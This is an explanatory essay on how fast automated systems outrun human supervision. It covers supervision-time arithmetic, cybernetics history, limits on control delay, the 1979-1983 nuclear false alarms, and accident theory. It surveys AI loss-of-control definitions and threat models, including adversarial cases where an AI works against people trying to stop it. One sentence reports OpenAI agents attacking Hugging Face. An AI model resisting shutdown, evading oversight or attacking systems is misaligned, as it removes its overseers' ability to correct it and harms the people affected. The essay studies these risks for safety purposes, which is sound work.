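# Automated organisations that act faster than people can supervise: failure, escalation and loss of control

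## What a fast automated response system is, and what controlling one means

A fast automated response system is an organisation or a network whose machines detect events and act on them before a person can review the action. Systems that can work this way include automated stock markets, missile defences, the relays that protect power grids, and groups of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools. These systems do useful work faster than any human staff could, but they can also repeat one mistake many times, or trigger one another, before anyone realises something is wrong. People have worried about losing control of machines since the early days of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

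At a hypothetical payments company, one program scores every transfer for signs of theft, another freezes the account if the score passes a limit, and a third writes to the customer. Nobody approves the freezes. The staff set the limit months ago, and a duty manager watches a screen of totals.

The company has good reasons to work like this. If a thief can empty an account in a minute, a ten-minute review comes too late, and a firm that holds payments for inspection will lose customers to a rival that clears them instantly. Volume matters as much as speed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that a defence able to shoot down any single missile may still fail against a thousand at once, and a fraud department has the same problem with the number of payments every payday. Human reviewers also have to be paid. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study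 from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure of this kind to push AI systems into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. Human review is often slower, more expensive and worse, so putting a person back in charge usually has drawbacks.

### The response loop and the people around it

The company's programs run a response loop. They sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then sense the result. Many fields use a version of this cycle. Managers learn "plan, do, check, act", and the American military strategist John Boyd taught "observe, orient, decide, act". Chin and colleagues reduce these to sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated for as long as the goal remains.

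The system is a loop because the machine's own actions change what it senses next. A thermostat relies on this when it heats the room, measures the warmer air and switches the heat off. The same property can make an error grow. A microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again and again until the loudspeaker howls. Suppose the payments company's software wrongly freezes an employer's account on payday. Wages fail to arrive, rent payments bounce, and hundreds of employees retry from other accounts. The scoring program classifies the burst of retries as theft and freezes those accounts too, even though no component has broken down.

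Two loops can do this to each other even when different owners run them. Chin and colleagues cite a 2011 case in which two Amazon booksellers used automatic repricing programs for the same book. The programs reacted to each other and drove the price above 23 million dollars, too high for either seller to expect a sale.

Writers on autonomous weapons have popularised three terms for the human role in such a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes each action and a person must approve it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person watches and can interrupt actions already under way. With humans out of the loop, people can neither approve actions nor interrupt them in time.

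Requiring a person to approve each action is probably the safest arrangement at low speed, but at high speed it either delays the response or makes the review superficial. Suppose the payments software proposes four freezes a minute and a clerk needs two minutes to examine each one. The company then needs eight clerks working without a break to keep up, and every freeze still comes two minutes late, after the thief has gone. A single clerk would have fifteen seconds per case and would end up approving freezes he had not understood, so his oversight would be nominal. Chin and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which someone overseeing a process too complex for them cannot decide and does nothing. They class it as predictable, a fault of how the organisation set up the oversight, and that seems right.

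The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is just as unclear, because it depends on how quickly a fault does damage. A duty manager with a working stop button is on the loop for a fault that takes a day to do damage, but may be out of it for one that takes five minutes.

### Supervision time

Supervision time is the total time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and make a stop take effect:

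supervision time = noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping

In an invented example, the payments software starts freezing the wrong accounts, and the duty manager notices an odd total after 2 minutes. It takes another 10 minutes to establish that the software is at fault and that there is no wave of real theft. Reaching someone with the authority to halt the system takes 5 minutes, and the halt takes 3 more to reach every server. The whole response takes 2 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 20 minutes. If the system takes four consequential actions a minute, it takes 4 × 20 = 80 before it is fully halted.

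The same sum shows which changes help. All figures here are equally invented.

| Change to the example | Supervision time | Actions before the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 minutes | 80 |
| An alarm makes noticing instant | 18 minutes | 72 |
| Staff halt first and investigate afterwards | 10 minutes | 40 |
| Staff halt first, with authority granted in advance | 5 minutes | 20 |
| No change in staff, but software ten times faster | 20 minutes | 800 |

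Better alarms do little here, because noticing the problem takes up little of the response time. Stopping the system before anyone understands the problem saves much more time, but it only makes sense where a stop does little harm. A payments company can probably survive an unnecessary ten-minute halt. Stopping a hospital's power supply or a missile defence system during an attack could do far more harm, so the people in charge have reason to spend those ten minutes understanding the problem first.

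*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, uses a driving analogy ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A car's total stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press them. A stop button is like the brake. Companies can test it and show it to a regulator, but the 17 minutes before anyone presses it depend on staffing, training and who answers the telephone at night.

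Each part of the sum can fail in its own way. Noticing suffers when people check only at intervals but trouble can arrive at any time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a guard who passes a door once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to get through unseen each time. Understanding can fail even after detection has succeeded. They also cite the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. That failure occurred within the machine's own loop, but a person watching a screen of totals can fail in the same way.

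The formula is crude. It assumes a steady rate of action, but when a system responds to its own results, the rate rises while people are still deciding what to do. It may overstate the harm because it counts every action taken after the fault begins, and some of the 80 freezes may have caught real thieves. It also leaves out harm that continues after the stop takes effect. Reversing 80 freezes takes longer than preventing another one, and missed wages will be late even if the freezes are reversed.

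AI Impacts lists an objection to this worry, which is that AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. Machines could greatly shorten the first two parts of the sum. I think the objection is strong for those parts but weaker for the decision. If a person keeps the decision, the response can't be faster than that person can decide. If the company automates the decision too, it has a second automated loop to protect against failures in the first, and someone has to supervise the second loop as well.

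### What "collective mind" can mean

People use terms such as "hive mind" or "collective mind" for machines that respond together. These terms are useful if they mean that the machines share information, coordinate their actions and, as a result, behave as one actor. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The simplest is pooled information. The payments programs all read one database, so when the scoring program marks a customer as a thief, the others rely on that label without checking it. Pooling gives the group more information than any member would have alone, but it also spreads mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI research teams in which a lead agent splits a question among specialised sub-agents working in parallel, and warns that errors can spread from one agent to the next. Investigators can usually check for pooling directly by looking at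 which data each program read.

Members can also coordinate without a director by adjusting to one another, as the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did. People do this constantly. Chin and colleagues give the example of research communities, which produce results across continents although no central office approves their decisions and many members never meet. However, similar behaviour does not prove coordination, because agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same moment without exchanging messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raised this possibility in February 2026, but noted that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited.

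The most contentious meaning is a goal that belongs to the group although nobody gave it to any member. Chin and colleagues take mathematics as their example. Nobody instructed the field to discover mathematical truths, but an observer can reasonably infer that goal from its history and daily practice. They concede that attributing a goal this way can be rather subjective. This is a serious weakness with machines, because an observer can read a purpose into almost any pattern after the fact. A claim about a group goal is stronger if it predicts what the group will do when circumstances change.

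A corporation "wants" profit in the sense that its behaviour tends towards profit and adjusts when something gets in the way. Chin and colleagues apply the same functional test to AI systems, and meeting it does not imply consciousness.

### Losing control, by degree

Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. Someone in control must be able to change goals when circumstances change. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with what happens in their environment. The parts of their organisation must not work against its larger aims. On this account, supervisors who react too slowly lack capacity, even if every sensor and switch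 works.

People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough. Any claim about lost control must also specify who lost it and at what level. During the 20 minutes of wrong freezes, the payments company loses control of account freezing but keeps control of the business. An employee who cannot pay the rent as a result has lost more than the company has. Losses at a lower level sometimes spread to higher ones. The paper notes that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five.

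Official definitions of loss of control are much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It treats everyday malfunctions as reliability problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people passively hand over control or AI systems undermine it.

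The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, uses a less demanding definition, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As Stix and colleagues observe, this loss need not be irreversible. The payments failure would fall outside the first two definitions because the company recovers by lunchtime. Whether it meets the European definition depends largely on the meaning of "reliably". If the software were an advanced general-purpose model, a lawyer could argue that a shutdown that comes 80 actions late is not a reliable one.

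Grading losses of control by how hard they are to reverse avoids some of this disagreement. A loss of control is brief if people regain control by ordinary means, as the payments company does. It is serious but recoverable if regaining control takes exceptional effort or involves heavy losses, and permanent if people cannot regain control at all. Stix and colleagues propose a similar scale: "deviation" for harm below the level of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent events as severe as human extinction.

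Their ladder ranks events by severity and persistence together, using economic impact as a proxy for both. For fast systems, it helps to assess the two separately, because a brief loss of control can still do severe damage. A driver who skids for two seconds may recover and finish the journey, or may crash and die. Automated weapons could likewise escape supervision for only a few minutes and cause irreversible damage.

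People can also lose control of a fast system that isn't resisting them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental loss of control, which includes groups of AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee. He recommends automatic cut-outs for the accidental kind, because breaking the connections that sustain a runaway ends it, and planned escalation for the adversarial kind, because an adversary adapts to each countermeasure. Real cases may involve both kinds.

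The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually rather than quickly, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, observes that under a loose definition, a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails technically counts as a loss of control. A term that covers both that and human extinction invites false alarms.

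*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It still supports continued monitoring, but warns that overestimating the risk could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. The paper covers AI that acts with broad autonomy, but simpler automated systems can also cause brief losses of control, as in the 2010 flash crash, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

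## 1948 to 1973: cybernetics and the first warnings about machine speed

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal *Science* that people could lose control of a machine simply because it worked faster than they did. His paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* had named a new field, which treated animals, machines and organisations as systems that steer by feedback, adjusting their actions in response to the results.

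### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener argued that human understanding of a machine has to keep pace with the machine's performance. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but if the machine finishes its task before anyone understands how it is doing so, their criticism comes too late to change anything. He therefore rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that they can so interfere at any time and change what it does.

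He also argued that an off switch is not enough, because the operator needs information to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who is unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsaleable stock may have bankrupted him. The factory is slow by a computer's standards, but the bottles pile up faster than news of the glut reaches the owner. Wiener expected similar trouble wherever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

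He thought machines that could learn made the problem worse. He pointed to an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the scoring in those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

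Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page reporting IBM experts' assurance that electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

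Samuel and Wiener changed their views little afterwards. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that computers could definitely get the upper hand and that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. In draft comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still judged the fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

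Samuel was right that we can explain what a machine does without giving it a will of its own. Wiener's best-known advice also depends on the machine's purpose coming from people. If people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Samuel was also right to resist the more dramatic parts of Wiener's article, which drew on fairy tales and on the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate mankind.

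But Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about time. The bottle factory does what its owner programmed it to do, and he is ruined anyway. Samuel could correctly say that the checkers program's strategy followed from rules he had written, but he could not have worked out that strategy in advance, or he would not have lost to it. In the 1981 comments he said computers were a million times faster than the brain, and he listed this among their benefits without asking how it affected supervision. Wiener had the better case on the narrow question of whether a machine's faithful obedience keeps people in control, but he had no measure of how slow people could be before they lost it.

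### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A supervisor can fail by having too few possible responses, as well as by being too slow. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, described this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in, and his law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

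Take a pumping station that can develop four faults, each of which only its own valve will cure. An operator with four valves can deal with all of them, provided he can tell the faults apart. An operator with two valves can cure two faults at most, and no amount of skill or effort will help with the others. In general:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With four faults and two valves, at least two outcomes remain possible, and the operator wants only one of them. In information theory, four equally likely faults carry two bits of uncertainty, and choosing between two valves can remove only one bit.

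The formula assumes that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Emergency stops are useful because they violate this assumption. A halt button has only two positions, but at a payments company it turns a hundred different software faults into one tolerable outcome, a short pause. A hospital's power supply can't be halted safely, so its operators need a different response to each kind of fault and enough information to choose between them.

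Ashby's law also explains why large organisations filter what reaches the top. A board of ten people cannot match the variety of a thousand workshops, so either the workshops handle most of their own disturbances or the board ignores nearly everything.

### Beer's firm as a nervous system, and Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, built a theory of organisation on this idea. *Brain of the Firm* (1972) compares a company to the human nervous system. A person does not consciously run the heart or decide how to keep each muscle balanced. The lower parts of the nervous system handle that, and the cortex hears about it only when something is wrong. Beer thought a firm should work the same way, and he gave it five functions:

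| Function | Job in the firm | Beer's bodily counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | The operating units, which run themselves day to day | Muscles and organs |
| System 2 | Coordination, which stops the units from upsetting one another | Sympathetic nervous system |
| System 3 | Management of the units as a whole, here and now | Base of the brain |
| System 4 | Watching the outside world and planning ahead | Upper brainstem and the senses |
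| System 5 | Policy and identity | Cortex |

In addition to ordinary reports, Beer wanted a direct route for alarms so that they would get immediate attention, as pain does. He called these alarms algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

Beer got the chance to try this on a national scale in Chile, where President Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many companies and had few people to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help, which led to Project Cybersyn. Each day, factories would send a few figures, such as output and absenteeism, by telex, a network of typewriters connected by telephone-style lines. In Santiago, a program called Cyberstride would compare each figure with its expected range and use statistical forecasting to distinguish a brief fluctuation from the start of a trend.

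If a figure looked wrong, the alert went first to the factory's own management, which had a set time to fix the problem. If it didn't, the alert went to the committee for that branch of industry and, after a further wait, to the development corporation. Managers kept their independence as long as they coped, and their superiors were not overloaded with reports. But every wait adds to supervision time, and if the waits are long, help arrives after the damage has spread. Shortening them sends the upper levels many problems that would have resolved on their own.

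Cybersyn was much less complete than it looks in photographs. The telex network did work, and it proved useful in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike and the government used it to locate goods and working lorries. An early version of Cyberstride ran on a small part of the economy, with data that often arrived late. The team finished a prototype of the operations room, with seven chairs facing wall displays, but the displays relied on hand-drawn slides and nobody ever ran the economy from it. An economic simulator and a scheme for citizens to signal their satisfaction with the government by turning a dial both stayed experimental. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

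Cybersyn's computers flagged problems, but people made every decision, usually on figures at least a day old. The system was therefore never a fast automated response system, and it offers no evidence that timed alerts can keep a fast machine under control. Its rule that an unsolved problem moves up a level when its time runs out is still a sensible safeguard against someone leaving a warning unanswered.

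### How much delay a supervisor can afford

Control theory provides the measure that Wiener lacked. Leong and Doyle's *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains the difficulty of control using the everyday example of balancing a stick on a fingertip. The further the stick leans, the faster it falls, and the hand always responds to where the stick was a moment ago. Most people can balance a long stick because it falls slowly enough, but a pencil falls too fast for them.

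Let x be the size of a disturbance, measured as the distance from where the system should be. Left alone, it grows at rate r. A supervisor pushes back in proportion to what he saw a delay d ago, with strength k:

dx/dt = r·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

Without a delay, any k larger than r shrinks the disturbance. To see roughly what delay does, suppose that x is changing slowly. Its value d minutes ago was then about x − d·(dx/dt), and substituting this into the equation gives

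(1 − k·d)·dx/dt = −(k − r)·x

The right-hand side pulls x back towards zero because k is larger than r. But if k·d is greater than 1, the bracket on the left is negative, so the direction reverses and the disturbance grows. The supervisor therefore needs k·d to be below 1. Since k must be larger than r, r·d must also be below 1.

*Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves the limit without the approximation. The longest tolerable delay is always shorter than 1/r, and it shrinks as the correction gets stronger. A correction barely above the minimum strength tolerates a delay of almost 1/r, but one at twice the minimum tolerates only about 0.6/r. A strong correction based on old information continues to act after the disturbance has gone, which creates a new disturbance in the opposite direction.

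Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. A disturbance that doubles every T minutes has r = 0.693/T, so the condition r·d < 1 becomes d < 1.44·T. If the disturbance doubles every 10 minutes, a supervisor has to act on information less than 14.4 minutes old. With a delay of 20 minutes, r·d is 1.39, and no choice of k will bring the disturbance under control. In the calculation below, the disturbance starts at 10 units and the first correction arrives after 20 minutes.

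| Minutes | No correction | Gentle correction (k = 1.1r) | Firm correction (k = 2r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 160 | 99 | 49 |
| 60 | 640 | 199 | −93 |
| 80 | 2,560 | 353 | −446 |

The gentle supervisor slows the growth but never stops it. The firm supervisor appears to be succeeding at 40 minutes but then overshoots, and by 80 minutes the system is further from its target, in the opposite direction, than it ever was under the gentle supervisor. With a delay of 5 minutes, the same firm correction would have almost eliminated the disturbance within an hour.

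Beer's timed alerts can fail this test too. If three levels of management each have five minutes to solve a problem before it moves up, the fourth level hears of it after 15 minutes, when the allowance of 14.4 minutes has already run out.

The equation is linear, so it lets the disturbance grow forever, but a real disturbance may run out of things to affect. Faulty payments software, for example, can freeze only as many accounts as the company has. Real growth can also speed up, and real supervisors can make only limited corrections. The bound also assumes that the supervisor makes proportional corrections while the system keeps running. It does not apply if the supervisor can safely switch everything off. He can then end the trouble after 20 minutes, or after 40, if the damage done by then is tolerable.

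A more sophisticated supervisor can also exceed the bound. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give the limit for the much wider class of linear controllers with fixed settings that must work at every delay from zero to d. For a single growing disturbance, r·d must then stay below 2. The supervisor with a 20-minute delay is within this limit, at 1.39, and would fail only if the disturbance doubled in less than about 7 minutes.

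A predictive controller bases each correction on an estimate of where the system will be when that correction takes effect, allowing for corrections already on their way. If its model of the system and its value for the delay are both exact, it can in principle cope with a delay of any length. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows how the delay re-enters the feedback loop when the model is wrong. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) notes that most published designs assume the delay is known perfectly.

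The margin for error can be small. *Stabilization of Linear Switched Systems with Long Constant Input Delay* (2025) simulated one system that switches between modes of behaviour and found that misjudging the delay by about 7 per cent was enough to cause instability or very poor performance. The margin also shrinks as the delay grows. *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2012) works through a simple case in which the controller expects a disturbance to stay constant, but it may grow or shrink a little at each step. The unexpected change has to stay below 50 per cent a step when the delay is one step, and below 10 per cent when it is nine steps.

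Prediction therefore helps most with familiar faults, whose growth people have measured before. When a fault is new, the supervisor still has to find out its growth rate, among other things, while the disturbance keeps doubling.

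## 1979 to 1993: nuclear false alarms and two theories of accidents

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers several times had only minutes to decide whether a computer's report of a nuclear attack was true. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, wrote that a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimates that the president has three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

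The American warning network sent its data to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside a Colorado mountain. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors and radars tracked the missiles, so a real attack should have shown up on both. The satellites and some of the radars also reported directly to all four command posts, which could compare the raw data with NORAD's analysis.

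False signals were routine. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 conference calls about harmless events, and another 78 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. If the danger looked serious, the posts moved to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and started protective measures. The final step, a conference with the president, had never happened.

### November 1979: a test scenario on the live screens

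On 9 November 1979 software that simulated a Soviet attack reached NORAD's live display, and the false warning went out automatically to the other posts. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the episode in a report to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

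By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that there was no attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to express confidence of this. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. In the memoir, Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when his military assistant, William Odom, called to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

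Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown had the best access to the records, but he also had reason to play down the alarm, and his memo ends with talking points to reassure Congress and the press. Kimball also dates Brzezinski's telephone call to June 1980.

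The cause of the false alarm is also uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was there to test NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

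Brown had already assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer made a recurrence impossible. On 6 March 1980 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and test data again went out as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). This time everyone involved knew that a test was under way and had an open voice line, so they caught the mistake at once.

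### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Early on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of those zeros with 2s at random. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the following timeline from official accounts that do not fully agree.

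| Time (a.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
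| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers had three reasons to disbelieve the displays: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The numbers looked wrong and differed between posts only because the chip failed at random. In November the simulated attack had been realistic and appeared at several posts at once, so the officers had to rely on the sensors.

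The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed anything false. This helped NORAD's officers reject the alarm, but it also kept them from seeing what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software trap installed after the first alarm failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. New instructions issued afterwards required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. Some details still don't fit the official explanation. During a brief precursor on 28 May, the display at one post showed 9,000 missiles, a number that stray 2s cannot produce, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make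 the suspect chip fail again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. They defended SAC's reaction as prudent, since an attack would destroy any bombers still on the ground and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. Their argument is fair as far as American procedure goes, but it does not settle what Soviet officers might have done on detecting an American alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official could only say he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

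The Russian Nuclear Forces Project gives the human safeguard less credit. In its reconstruction, 26 minutes passed between NORAD's first all-clear and the formal one, and the threat assessment conference began after everyone had decided that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure that all parties knew there was no threat. But calling it also started the measures that launched an aircraft. People took only a few minutes to understand the problem and spent most of the supervision time stopping the response.

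### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

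Petrov reported the alarm as false, by most accounts after about five minutes. According to Physics Today, he later said that a real first strike would have used a barrage of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the satellite technology. He had to give his opinion before the best cross-check, ground radar, could have picked up real missiles. Some minutes later, the radars showed nothing unusual.

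Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises his decision but disputes that claim. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above his had to assess it. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning, meaning before any enemy warhead had exploded. At most, its leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which enabled the forces to receive a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

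This is a good description of the procedure, which would have made an immediate launch very unlikely. The description is weaker evidence of how frightened leaders would have behaved, and a preliminary command would still have removed one barrier to launch during a tense autumn. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders could risk waiting for explosions before retaliating only if someone would still be able to order the retaliation afterwards. For this they relied partly on a backup called Perimeter. If the ordinary chain of command no longer existed, special rockets would broadcast launch orders in flight, directly to the missile silos.

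Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the leaders' preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to issue a launch order, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were gone. Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed a mode, often called the Dead Hand, in which the order would follow automatically once those conditions held. Documents from the period show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. It remains unknown how much discretion the officers in the reserve post had.

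Press accounts often drop these distinctions. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, describes a system that would trigger launches automatically. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. This is closer to the evidence, because such a launch can still involve a crew.

Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trust that retaliation will follow have less reason to act on an early warning. But a false reading of the conditions would reach a few officers in a bunker, who would have no superior to consult.

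### Perrow: accidents built into the design

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable however careful people are. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event triggers the next and leaves no time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled, but the way it fails is easy to understand. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but staff usually have weeks to sort them out. A nuclear plant has both properties, so sooner or later several small failures will interact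 in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

The June alarm fits this description well. A worn-out chip corrupted a message sent as a precaution to check the lines, so that it reported thousands of missiles. Two minutes later, SAC's crews were starting their engines. Perrow argued that backups and safety devices often cause trouble in this way, because each adds parts that can interact.

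Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves time only for rehearsed responses under central control. He thought no organisation could fully provide both local freedom and central control.

The theory's main weakness is that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, a complaint the sociologist Andrew Hopkins made in 1999. Without a measure, an analyst can always decide after an accident that the system was complex and tightly coupled, so the theory predicts very little.

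### High reliability and the flight deck

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous, fast-moving operations for years with very few serious accidents. The group studied air traffic control, electric power and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for equipment and people, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. They also observed that carrier crews dealt with Perrow's conflict by switching between the two styles. The formal hierarchy governed routine work, but when trouble came, whoever knew most about the problem made the decision, whatever their rank.

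Karl Weick and Roberts tried to explain how this works in their 1993 paper *Collective Mind in Organizations*. When a jet lands, the pilot flies the approach, a signal officer judges it and can order another attempt, other sailors set the arresting cables for the aircraft's weight, and the deck crew clears the landing area. Nobody controls every detail, and the crew has no time for discussion.

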